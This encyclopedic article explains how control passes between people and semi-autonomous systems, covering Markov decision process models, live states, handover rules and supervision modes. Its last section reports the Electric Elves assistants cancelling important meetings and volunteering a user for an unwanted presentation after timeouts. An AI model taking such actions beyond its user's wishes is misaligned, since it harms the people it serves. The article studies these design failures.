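# Semi-autonomous systems: how control passes between people, agents and automated supervisors

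## What a semi-autonomous system is

A semi-autonomous system does part of a task by itself and depends on a supervisor, usually a person, for the rest. Some robots, cars and software agents are semi-autonomous. A common example is a car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads. The person in the driver's seat has nothing to do on those roads, but the car has to get that person to take the wheel before the route leaves them. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) use this car as their main application in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*. They point out that the change can fail because the driver is distracted or time runs out, and the car must then pull over. They call the driver and the car *actors*, meaning that either can be in control, and they call a change from one to the other a *transfer of control*.

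### Definition and types

Artificial intelligence has no standard definition of autonomy. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) adopts a working definition in which an autonomous system can make and carry out a plan for its assigned goals without human intervention, even when something unexpected happens. A semi-autonomous system can do this under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. Whether a machine is autonomous or semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on its task. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is close to autonomous on one open floor but semi-autonomous on two floors joined by a staircase, because somebody has to carry it up the stairs.

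Zilberstein focuses on systems in which transferring control is a normal part of the work. He leaves aside accident-prevention devices, which take control only in exceptional danger. An example is a car that briefly takes over from its driver to prevent a collision.

He gives three reasons why a system might need a person:

- The person may be better at observing the situation or inferring what is going on. Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project, conceded in 2012 that sensing was not yet reliable enough for cases such as a plastic bag blowing across the road, which a car may ignore, or a policeman signalling traffic to stop, whom it may not.
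- The person may have actions that the system lacks, such as climbing stairs.
- The person may be more competent at an action that both can attempt. Zilberstein's example is removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

A system can need help for any of these reasons and still plan as if it were the only actor in the world. Zilberstein calls this a type I system. The Roomba is one, because its owner can carry it upstairs but its plans never include that step. The Curiosity rover on Mars is another. When it meets certain difficulties, such as high resistance to turning its wheels, it may stop, report its status to Earth and wait for instructions. Some irregularities send it into a "safe mode", in which it keeps its battery charged and stays in contact while engineers assess the situation and make a new plan. The rover's planner cannot work out what those engineers might do for it, so any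 guarantee that it stays in a live state, one from which it can still reach its goal with help, has to come from its designers' knowledge.

A type II system includes human help in its plans. A Roomba of this type could text its owner to ask to be moved to the second floor, and treat the owner's response as a step in its plan. To do this, it needs a model of the owner, and people are hard to model. Their competence changes as they learn, and they need time to switch tasks, especially when they are tired. Even skilled people make mistakes, and other demands on their attention delay their answers. Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always stays in a live state under its model of human behaviour, so the reliability of that claim depends on how accurate the model is.

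### Decision processes

The usual tool for planning of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a cost *C(s, a)* for taking an action in a state, and a probability *T(s, a, s′)* that the action leads to each possible next state *s′*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the system got there. A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy minimises the expected total cost *V(s)* from each state onward, which satisfies

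*V(s)* = min over *a* of [ *C(s, a)* + Σ *T(s, a, s′) V(s′)* ],

where the sum runs over all next states and *V* is zero at the goal. In words, the cost of being somewhere is the cost of the best next step plus the average cost of wherever that step leads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car from the earlier example is at a junction and can take one of two roads to its destination. It can drive itself all the way by motorway in 40 minutes. An unmapped road takes 30 minutes, but the driver must take over. If the driver fails to do so, the car pulls over and loses 15 minutes until the driver is ready. An attentive driver takes over with probability 0.8 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. The unmapped road therefore takes an average of 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 33 minutes with an attentive driver and 30 + 0.9 × 15 = 43.5 minutes with a distracted one. The best policy is to take the unmapped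 road when the driver is attentive and the motorway when the driver is distracted, which no type I system could do because it would have to choose its route according to the driver's state.

This calculation assumes that the car can detect whether the driver is attentive. Normally it cannot, so the model has to be a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the system receives noisy signals about the state instead of observing it directly. The system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every signal. Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.6 that the driver is attentive. The unmapped road then takes 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 43.5 = 37.2 minutes on average, which is still less than the motorway. A cabin camera then signals that the driver is looking away, which it does 10% of the time for attentive drivers and 60% of the time for distracted ones. By Bayes'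 rule, the belief falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2. The expected time on the unmapped road rises to 41.4 minutes, so the car should take the motorway. Wray and colleagues use a POMDP for this part of the problem, with noisy sensors that monitor the driver and actions that include sending the driver messages.

A basic MDP has a single decision-maker, so it must be extended to model two actors. In a 2010 conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues start from two ordinary MDPs, one for the machine and one for its supervisor. A robot and a surgeon operating on the same patient, for example, face the same states and share an objective, but have different actions with different chances of success. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) applies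 the idea to a robotic arm that either a program or a remote operator can move. The arm's two MDPs differ only in their transition probabilities, and a third MDP describes how the operator's attention changes. Zilberstein's reasons for needing a person can also be expressed mathematically. Extra actions enlarge the supervisor's action set, greater competence improves the transition probabilities, and better observation requires a partially observable model.

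### Origins

The arrangement is older than these models and comes from remote manipulation. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly a time delay disturbs a person steering a distant vehicle or arm. The same problem soon appeared in space with the lunar lander Surveyor. An operator who sees the result of each movement late has to move, wait and move again. Sheridan and others found a way around the delay by giving the distant machine its own computer. The operator sends goals, constraints and plans, and the machine handles the moment-to-moment feedback and reports back on progress and difficulties. Sheridan compares this to a supervisor directing a subordinate, hence the name *supervisory control*. It also helped when there was no delay but the machine had to react faster than a distant operator could. Sheridan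 and Verplank (1978) extended the work to underwater machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control as an arrangement in which one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The report called the field's researchers "neophytes" at designing such systems and noted that government and industry were adopting the technology regardless.

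Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages. The supervisor *plans* by understanding the process and setting goals and constraints, then *teaches* the machine by turning the plan into instructions. While the machine works, the supervisor *monitors* it, and *intervenes* if the instructions need revision or the situation calls for more direct control. Afterwards, the supervisor *learns* from what happened. The stages form a short loop from intervening back to teaching within the task, and a longer one through learning to the next plan.

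Sheridan's scheme has lasted, with changes. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflow. The resulting workflow has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Sheridan's scheme had no separate stages for waiting and reviewing. The machines he described mostly carried out goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent has more freedom in how it does the job. The study describes what experienced users do but does not test whether they supervise well.

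In Sheridan's cycle, the supervisor judges when to step in. Research on *adjustable autonomy*, mostly from multi-agent systems, gives part of that judgement to the machine, which can decide that it needs help and ask for it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) says the agent should choose the strategy for transferring control that has the highest expected utility, and uses a Markov decision process (MDP) to find it. The problem has returned with agents built on language models. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe a personal assistant that may reschedule a routine appointment by itself but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting. It needs to ask often enough to avoid overstepping, but it is useless if it asks about everything. They trace this problem of deciding whether to act, ask, wait,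 interrupt, refuse or transfer control, directly to the older work on adjustable autonomy.

### Modes of supervision

People often use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe a supervisor. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on whether the process would still produce its output without the person. If it could not, the person is *in* the loop and works as a gate. If it still would by default, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the output, the person is *on* the loop and works as a switch. The usual scales of automation make this difference easy to miss. At one step of a well-known scale, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. An inattentive supervisor blocks every action at the first step and lets every action through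 at the second, even though moving between them looks like a small increase in machine authority.

Supervisors on the loop also differ in when they can act:

- *Synchronous* supervision happens in real time, so that the supervisor can stop an action before or while it takes effect.
- *Asynchronous* supervision is review after the fact, for instance of daily logs, and can only change what the system does in future.
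- *Anticipatory* supervision sets limits before the system runs, and revises them in the light of how it behaved.

Baum and Laux separate these modes by whether a review can still change a decision before the decision takes effect, not by how much time passes. So they count a review as synchronous even when a system holds a day's decisions until somebody has reviewed them.

A single car can involve several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver must confirm a lane change before the car makes it, which puts the driver in the loop. The car chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand supervises it in the anticipatory mode. In the car that can drive itself only on mapped roads, the driver's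 role changes during the trip. The driver is on the loop while the roads are mapped and becomes a gate where the mapped roads end, because the trip stops there unless the driver takes the wheel.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of asynchronous supervision. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, at least five a week, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it was used, and the team updated the model with it only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. A redesigned interface eased the monotony somewhat, but their doubt remained. The group was small and the single update surely added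 to the doubt, but any supervisor who acts only after the fact is less directly connected to the results.

None of these labels indicates how good the supervision is. A person who clicks "approve" on every request without thinking is in the loop by the causal test but isn't overseeing anything. Baum and Laux therefore use "human oversight" only when a person on the loop is prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene.

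### Transfer and blended control

When both a person and a machine can steer, there are two ways to arrange it. Under transfer of control exactly one actor steers at a time. Under *blended* control the system merges both inputs into one command, for example as

*u* = *α u*<sub>human</sub> + (1 − *α*) *u*<sub>machine</sub>,

where *u* is the steering angle and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the human input. A lane-keeping device that nudges the wheel while the driver steers is an everyday case. Older writing on remote manipulation speaks of "trading" and "sharing" control for the same distinction. Current usage is less tidy, and *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* uses "shared autonomy" for a policy that switches control between operator and program, which is transfer.

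Wray and colleagues require exactly one actor to be in control. A designer can then check, for every state, whether that actor is competent there. When control is blended, there may be no single actor to check. However, transferring control becomes a risky step, and the step differs depending on who is taking over. In the model of Mouaddib and colleagues, the machine can take control at any moment, but a human operator first needs several time steps to build up enough attention.

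That asymmetry exists because the supervisor is a person, but the supervisor may not have to be one. Zilberstein's definition uses the word "human", but his three reasons would apply equally to a second program with better sensors, an extra robot arm or a more reliable skill. Mouaddib and colleagues already allow their "supervision unit" to be a human or another system. A program does not get tired or need time to look up from a phone, but it may make the same mistake every time or share the blind spots of the agent it supervises. How much of a framework built around a human supervisor would still hold if a program took that role?

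## The formal model of shared control

Wray and colleagues model shared control as a Markov decision process in which each state also records who is in control and each action also names who should be in control next. Only three functions are specific to the human supervisor. They specify what happens when the human acts, which situations the human can handle, and how likely the human is to take over when asked. The rest of the model applies to any actor. Wray's doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), gives a fuller account with proofs and a complete driving model.

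### Components

The 2016 paper uses the letter *A* for both actors and actions. In the dissertation, Wray calls the set of actors *I* and defines a semi-autonomous system by seven components, ⟨*I, S, A, T, C, G, L*⟩:

- *I* is the set of actors. The 2016 paper requires at least a human and an agent, but in the dissertation only the agent is compulsory.
- *S* is the set of states. Each state is a pair ⟨*s, i*⟩ of an ordinary state *s*, such as a road junction, and the actor *i* in control there.
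- *A* is the set of actions. Each action is a pair ⟨*a, j*⟩ of an ordinary action *a*, such as turning left, and the actor *j* that should be in control next.
- *T* and *C* are the transition function and the cost function, as in any Markov decision process.
- *G* is the set of goal states.
- *L* is the set of live states, in which the actor in control can act competently.

The state has to include the actor because what happens next depends on who is driving. On an unmapped road, the car reaches its destination if the human is driving, but the trip ends in failure if the agent is. Including the actor makes the model larger, though not by much. A map with 100 junctions and two actors has 200 states.

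A single policy covers all the actors, including the human, so the planner also chooses the human's actions. In the driving model, the driver follows the route guidance, but real drivers sometimes ignore it. If a driver takes a different turn, the policy still has an action for wherever the car ends up, but the planner's original estimate of the trip's cost will be wrong.

### The transition function

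Suppose the system is in state ⟨*s, i*⟩, takes action ⟨*a, j*⟩ and arrives in state ⟨*s′, k*⟩. Actor *i* was in control, the policy wanted *j* to be next, and *k* is the actor that ends up in control. Two functions determine how likely this is. The first, *T<sub>i</sub>(s, a, s′)*, is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′* when actor *i* carries it out. Each actor has its own version. The second is the transfer function, *ρ(s, i, j, k)*, the probability that *k* ends up in control after an attempt to pass control from *i* to *j*. Wray and colleagues combine them in three cases:

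| Case | Condition | Probability of reaching ⟨*s′, k*⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requests a transfer and control stays put | *i = j = k* | *T<sub>i</sub>(s, a, s′)* |
| The policy requests a transfer | *i ≠ j* | *T<sub>i</sub>(s, a, s′) × ρ(s, i, j, k)* |
| Control changes without a request | *i = j* but *k ≠ i* | 0 |

When the policy requests a transfer, the old actor still carries out the ordinary action, so the second row contains *T<sub>i</sub>* rather than *T<sub>j</sub>*. The new actor takes over in the next state. If the driver needs to be in control of a car at a certain junction, the policy therefore has to request the transfer on the road leading up to it.

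The transfer function *ρ* allows for failed transfers. After a request to the human, the next controller *k* may be the human, or it may still be the agent, even if the agent can't handle what comes next. Wray and colleagues calculate *ρ* from their POMDP of the driver.

The second row multiplies two probabilities, so it treats the outcomes of the action and the handover as independent given the present state. This is harmless in the driving model, where each turn leads to exactly one junction. It would be wrong for a system in which one event affects both outcomes, such as a sudden obstacle that might delay the car and slow the driver's response. A designer would then need a transition function that gives the joint probability of the two outcomes.

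The zero in the third row means that no actor, whether the driver or the car, can take control unless the policy has requested a transfer.

### Live states and dead ends

The capability function *ψ(s)* gives the set of actors that can act competently in the ordinary state *s*. On a mapped road this set contains the human and the agent, and on an unmapped road only the human. A state ⟨*s, i*⟩ is live if the actor in control belongs to that set:

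*L* = { ⟨*s, i*⟩ : *i* ∈ *ψ(s)* }.

The same unmapped road is thus a live state with the human at the wheel and not with the agent.

Wray and colleagues add two constraints: every goal state must be live, and no action may lead from a non-live state to a live one. A system that leaves the live states can therefore never reach its goal, so every non-live state is a *dead end*. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the general definition: a dead end is a state from which no policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal. This differs from a deadlock, a state with no available action, which *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) excludes by assumption. A system in a dead end may still have actions available, but none can get it to the goal.

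"Live" had a different meaning a year earlier. For Zilberstein in 2015, it meant only that the system could still reach its goal with help. His example of a dead end is a Mars rover that has drained its battery and can no longer charge it. The 2016 definition asks instead whether a competent actor is in control. The two definitions can disagree in both directions:

- The agent drives onto an unmapped road with an alert driver in the next seat. In the 2015 sense the state is live if the driver could take the wheel and finish the trip. In the 2016 sense it is not, and the second constraint rules out any recovery.
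- A competent driver is at the wheel, but a flood has destroyed the only bridge to the destination. In the 2016 sense the state is live. In the 2015 sense it is a dead end.

Wray's driving model avoids the second disagreement by requiring that every junction in the road network be reachable from every other. A live state then meets both definitions, as long as the human can drive on every road and eventually takes over when asked. The first disagreement remains, because the model treats every lapse in competence as final. That is a reasonable precaution for a car at speed, but too strict for a system whose mistakes somebody can undo. Wray adopts the stricter rule to make dead ends easier to analyse. A designer can read the live states from *ψ* without first working out which states can reach the goal.

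### Strong and weak systems

A policy is *strong* if it never leaves the live states. Formally, Wray requires that every sequence of states and actions the policy could produce with a probability above zero, from any live starting state and over any number of steps, contain only live states. A system is strong if it has an optimal policy that is strong. In the 2016 paper, every other system is *weak*.

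Under this definition, a policy fails if it has any chance of reaching a dead end, whether that chance is one in a million or 10%.

The dissertation adds a middle category, the *conditionally strong* policy, which stays in live states from at least one live starting state. Read literally, this definition is easy to meet, because the goal is itself a live state and a system that starts there has nothing left to do. The label is informative only if the designer also names the starting state.

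A system with a strong policy available is still weak if a lower-cost policy that risks a dead end counts as better. Whether it does depends on the cost the model assigns to dead ends. Wray and colleagues treat planning as a *stochastic shortest path* problem, where the aim is to minimise the expected total cost of reaching the goal. The standard theory requires that at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty, and that any policy which might never reach it has an infinite expected cost. Under these conditions, an optimal policy avoids dead ends no matter how much time a risky route would save. If no policy can avoid dead ends, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the policies cannot be ranked by expected cost.

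### A choice between two routes

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An agent is driving a car and can take either of two routes to the destination. The short route takes 20 minutes but ends on a road that only the human can drive. The long route takes 26 minutes, and the agent can drive all of it. The trip counts as complete no matter who is in control on arrival.

On the short route, the car can ask the driver to take over before the mapped roads end. Each request succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If every request fails, the agent drives onto a road it cannot handle, which is a dead end. The chance of this is 10% with one request and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% with two.

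In a stochastic shortest path problem, the long route is the best choice. More requests do not help, because even six leave a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite cost, which makes the expected cost infinite. The car would drive six extra minutes on every trip to avoid that chance.

Kolobov and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first is to assign a dead end a finite penalty *D*, here measured in minutes. With one request, the short route then averages 20 + 0.1*D* minutes, including the penalty, which is less than 26 if *D* is below 60. With two requests it averages 20 + 0.01*D*, which is less than 26 if *D* is below 600. If the designer sets the penalty at two hours, the short route averages 32 minutes with one request and 21.2 with two, so the second request changes the best route.

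A finite price needs some care. If the system simply paid *D* on reaching a dead end, a state with a slim chance of success could cost more than the dead end itself, because the system would pay for the attempt and then probably pay *D* as well. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the system give up and pay *D* as soon as the expected cost of continuing reaches that amount:

*V(s)* = min { *D*, min over *a* of [ *C(s, a)* + Σ *T(s, a, s′) V(s′)* ] }.

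In the two-route example, giving up at the start means not making the trip. The change is equivalent to adding an action, available in every state, that ends the task at a cost of *D*. Ordinary planning algorithms can then solve the problem, since the goal is always reachable.

The second alternative applies when no finite cost seems acceptable for failure. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. They first select the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choose the one with the lowest cost, counting only the attempts that succeed. For the car, this is again the long route, which is certain to succeed. If the long route were closed, the rule would still select two requests over one. The standard calculation could not rank these options because both would have an infinite cost.

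A high enough finite penalty *D* leads to the same policies as this stricter rule. For the car, with at most two requests, the threshold is 600 minutes. At exactly 600, both routes have an expected cost of 26, but one carries a 1% chance of never arriving, so routes with the same expected cost can differ in risk. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose *D*, but a guess of 500 was high enough on all 21 benchmark problems they examined, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than applying the stricter rule.

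The dead end does not need a penalty if the car can avoid it. Suppose that when both requests fail, the car makes a *safe stop*, pulling over until the driver is ready, which adds 15 minutes. The short route then takes 20 + 0.01 × 15 = 20.15 minutes on average and has no dead end.

| Plan | Chance of a dead end | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, one request | 10% | 20 + 0.1*D* |
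| Short route, two requests | 1% | 20 + 0.01*D* |
| Long route | 0 | 26 |
| Short route, one request, safe stop | 0 | 21.5 |
| Short route, two requests, safe stop | 0 | 20.15 |

Even if the parked car had to keep requesting a handover, and each 15-minute wait had a 0.9 probability of success, the average time would be only 20.17 minutes.

The safe stop also changes the category of the system, even though the car, the roads and the driver stay the same. Without it, and with an infinite penalty for dead ends, the system is conditionally strong. At the first junction, the car can avoid all risk by choosing the long route, but a car already near the end of the short route cannot, even though its state is still live. With the safe stop, the car can stay in live states from any live state, so the system is strong. With a penalty of two hours and no safe stop, the best policy from the first junction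 carries a 1% chance of a dead end.

### Why the driving model is strong

Wray's driving model makes the safe stop a third actor, "parked", alongside the human and the vehicle. Nobody really controls a parked car, but treating "parked" as an actor preserves the rule that exactly one actor is in control. The human and the parked actor are capable at every junction, and the vehicle is capable wherever at least one road out is suitable for it. If the vehicle tries to take an unsuitable road, it enters a permanent failure state in which no actor is capable. The goal is to be at the destination with the human in control.

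Wray proves that this system is strong by showing that every live state has a route to the goal:

- With the human in control, the driver can follow the roads to the destination, because the network connects every junction to every other and the human can drive on all of them.
- With the car parked, each request has some chance of success. If the car keeps asking, the human eventually takes over with probability 1.
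- With the vehicle in control, at least one suitable road leads onward. The vehicle takes it and asks the human to take over on the way. The attempt ends with the human in control or the car parked, because the best handover policy always aborts before it runs out of time.

Wray and colleagues assume that the safe stop works every time, and the proof depends on this. A car in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge may have nowhere to pull over. If safe stops failed 5% of the time in the two-route example, the short route with two requests would reach a dead end on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of trips, or one in 2,000. The average time would hardly change, but the system would no longer be strong.

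The proof also depends on an accurate map. If *ψ* lists a road as suitable for the vehicle but roadworks have since changed it, the vehicle can leave the live states in reality while still being classified as safe in the model.

### Assumptions about the human

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the human is capable in every state. Without it, a parked car might have nobody competent to hand over to. In the handover model, the driver's condition affects whether the driver takes control but not what happens next, so a distracted driver who takes the wheel drives as well as an attentive one from then on.

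*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* models a less idealised human. In its robotic arm example, the operator succeeds in moving a small object 95% of the time and a large one 75% of the time, compared with 85% and 50% for the program. The operator can take over only when paying attention. A capability function has to convert such rates into a yes or a no, so the result depends on the threshold the designer chooses. If "capable" means succeeding at least 80% of the time, both actors are capable with small objects and neither with large ones, so no state that calls for moving a large object is live. At 70% the operator becomes capable with large objects, and at 50% the program does too. The threshold should depend on the consequences of failure. If a dropped object can be picked up again, the transition probabilities and costs already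 account for the failure, and *ψ* should exclude only actors whose mistakes cannot be undone.

The transfer function raises a different problem, because failures to respond often have a common cause. In the two-route example, two requests reduced the risk from 10% to 1% because they were independent. Suppose the driver is asleep on 8% of trips and answers no requests, and that each request fails 2% of the time on the other trips. A single request still fails on about 10% of trips, but two requests now fail together on about 8%. A designer who measured only single requests and assumed they were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

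With a safe stop, the same error matters much less. The short route would take 20 + 0.08 × 15 = 21.2 minutes on average instead of 20.15, and still have no dead end. Wray's proof requires only a working safe stop and a human who eventually takes over, not an accurate value of *ρ* for requests to the human. If the human never takes over, the car stays parked. That state is live by the 2016 definition, because the car can park competently, but a dead end by the 2015 definition, because the car will never arrive.

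Every such guarantee still depends on a model of the human. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that most planning methods for switching control assume known models of human and machine performance, which may be unavailable or change over time. It instead proposes learning from experience when to give control to the human or the machine.

The ban on unrequested transfers is also unrealistic for most supervisors, whose main safeguard is being able to step in. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can override the machine without its agreement, and a parameter represents how inclined the human is to do so. When the machine's performance declines, a tired or trusting operator waits longer to step in than an alert one. The machine can take control from the human only if both agree.

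Replacing the zero in the transition function with a state-dependent probability would allow Wray's model to include overrides. Whether the system stayed strong would then depend on *ψ*. If the human is capable everywhere, an override can only lead to another live state. Otherwise, the human could take control from a capable agent in a state where the human is incapable, and no policy could prevent this because the policy does not initiate overrides. In 2015, Zilberstein proposed that a strong system should override human actions that lead to dead ends. The 2016 transition function also forbids this kind of override.

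Mirsky and colleagues say that a model of control transfer for agents built on language models must handle uncertain results from the agent's tools, whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do, and whether a human is available. Three of these fit naturally into Wray's model. Tool results belong in the agent's transition function, availability affects *ρ*, and an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can be a dead end.

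Permission is harder to fit into the model, because *ψ* describes competence. An agent may be able to send a payment that its user has told it not to send. Mirsky and colleagues argue that greater autonomy should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen, so a designer would need to add a second function for permission and require both competence and permission. A software agent can usually pause as its safe stop, but a pause halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable. The agent would first have to finish or undo the move, and the model would have to include that time in the handover.

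## Rules for when control changes hands

An optimal policy for a semi-autonomous system determines when to request a transfer of control, but a designer needs a full set of states, penalties and probabilities to compute one. Many systems therefore use simpler rules. The simplest is a list of situations in which the human must be in control. Richer rules also depend on how often each actor makes mistakes, how long the human takes to reply, how attentive the human already is, and whether an attempt to take over will succeed.

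### Fixed conditions

A fixed condition assigns control according to the current situation. In one of Wray's route planners, the car may drive itself on main roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and the human drives on all other roads. To apply the rule, the car only needs to know which road it is on. Similarly, a software agent can have a fixed list of actions that require approval, such as sending money or deleting files.

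Such lists are easy to check, and users can write their own. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe describe an example in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software assistant that managed meetings. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others listed situations in which the assistant could only ask the user.

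A prohibition can affect an assistant's choices in situations it doesn't mention. If the constraints rule out every action in some state, the assistant has to avoid that state, and therefore any earlier action that might lead there. Scerri and colleagues merged the constraints of all their users into a set of ten, more than any single user was able or willing to write. The merged set ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in their model of a meeting. In the remaining states, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.3 to 2.5, so the assistant still had many choices to make.

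Fixed conditions fail when they leave out something that matters. A road that is easy at noon may be dangerous in fog. An assistant that must ask its user before arranging a meeting has to wait if the user is on a plane, even if the other people have already waited a long time. Adding more conditions does not always help, because a list long enough to cover every risk would make the agent ask about almost everything.

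### Confidence thresholds

With a confidence threshold instead of a list, the agent estimates the chance that its decision is right and asks the human if that chance is below, say, 95%. Scerri and colleagues cite Gunderson and Martin's (1999) work on maintenance robots, in which uncertainty was the only reason for a robot to give up control.

A confidence threshold can cover situations that nobody thought to list, but only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that reports 98% confidence but is wrong 10% of the time will often act when it should ask. Accurate confidence is not enough, because some mistakes do more harm than others. An agent that is 95% sure can safely order lunch, but probably should not wire a year's rent. The threshold also doesn't account for whether the human would do better or how long they would take to reply.

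### Weighing the costs

A cost-benefit rule includes these missing quantities. If the agent decides alone, its expected loss is its error rate times the loss from a mistake. If it asks, the expected loss is the human's error rate times the same loss, plus the cost of interrupting the human and the cost of waiting for the reply. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(agent's error rate − human's error rate) × loss > cost of asking + cost of waiting.

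Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes a mistake in 4% of decisions and the human in 1%, and that each mistake costs $500. Asking the human then avoids an average of 0.03 × $500 = $15 in mistakes per decision. If an interruption costs $3 and each minute of waiting costs $0.50, the agent should ask when the reply will take less than 24 minutes and decide alone when it will take longer. For example, asking costs $8 if the reply takes 10 minutes and $18 if it takes 30.

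The same inequality shows what a confidence threshold should be. The agent should ask when its error rate exceeds the human's error rate plus the cost of asking and waiting divided by the loss. With the other numbers unchanged, this gives:

| Loss from a mistake | Ask above this error rate (10-minute reply) | Ask above this error rate (30-minute reply) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 17% | 37% |
| $500 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
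| $5,000 | 1.16% | 1.36% |

A single threshold works only if the stakes and the reply time hardly vary. An agent with a 5% threshold would ask too often about $50 decisions and too rarely about $5,000 ones.

The human's error rate is probably the hardest number to estimate. It has to apply to the decisions the agent would pass on, which may be harder than average. Mirsky and colleagues note that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. If the human in the example were wrong on 3% of these decisions, asking would save only $5, less than the $8 cost of a 10-minute reply.

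Eric Horvitz's calendar program LookOut (1999) chose between acting, doing nothing and opening a dialogue with the user by comparing the expected utility of each, based on the probability that the user wanted the action. Scerri and colleagues point out that LookOut did not allow for a user who fails to answer in time.

A rule based on the average reply time can also miss a better option. Suppose 80% of replies arrive after 2 minutes and the other 20% after 42 minutes, which again averages 10 minutes. If no reply has come after 2 minutes, the agent would have to wait 40 more, at a cost of $20, for a benefit of $15, so it should stop waiting and decide alone. The average cost of asking, including the $15 lost whenever the agent gives up, is then $3 + 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × ($1 + $15) = $7, compared with $8 if it always waits. The basic rule misses this $1 saving because it compares only acting now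 with waiting until the reply arrives.

### Strategies

Scerri and colleagues replace this single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. They write H for giving the decision to the human and A for giving it to the agent. A third step, D, allows more time for the decision by changing an arrangement with other people, for example by postponing a meeting. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides alone. In HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones if no reply comes, and decides alone if there is still no reply.

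To compare strategies, a designer has to estimate:

- how good each actor's decision would be, taking into account both the chance of a mistake and its cost
- how likely a reply is at each moment
- how the cost of waiting builds up
- how much each postponement costs and how far it moves the deadline.

No strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different reply times and abilities, and calculated the best strategy for each group. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable actor and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that actor a brief chance and then let the agent decide. Longer sequences of transfers were useful between these extremes. About 70% of the best strategies included more than one transfer.

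### Electric Elves

The idea of planning several steps came from a failure in Electric Elves, a system that ten people used at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute between June and December 2000. Each user had an assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday's hardest regular task was to decide whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device.

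In the first version, Friday learned from its user's answers. Whenever it had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning algorithm turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask. If the second tree said to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. This improved matters, but when the system ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

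- One Friday generalised too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out and it had to choose something.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, also after the time limit expired.

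The same time limit applied to every decision, although a wrong cancellation does far more harm than a short delay. The repeated delays came instead from a rule that Friday had learned and was applying correctly, but that didn't factor in the nuisance to everyone else.

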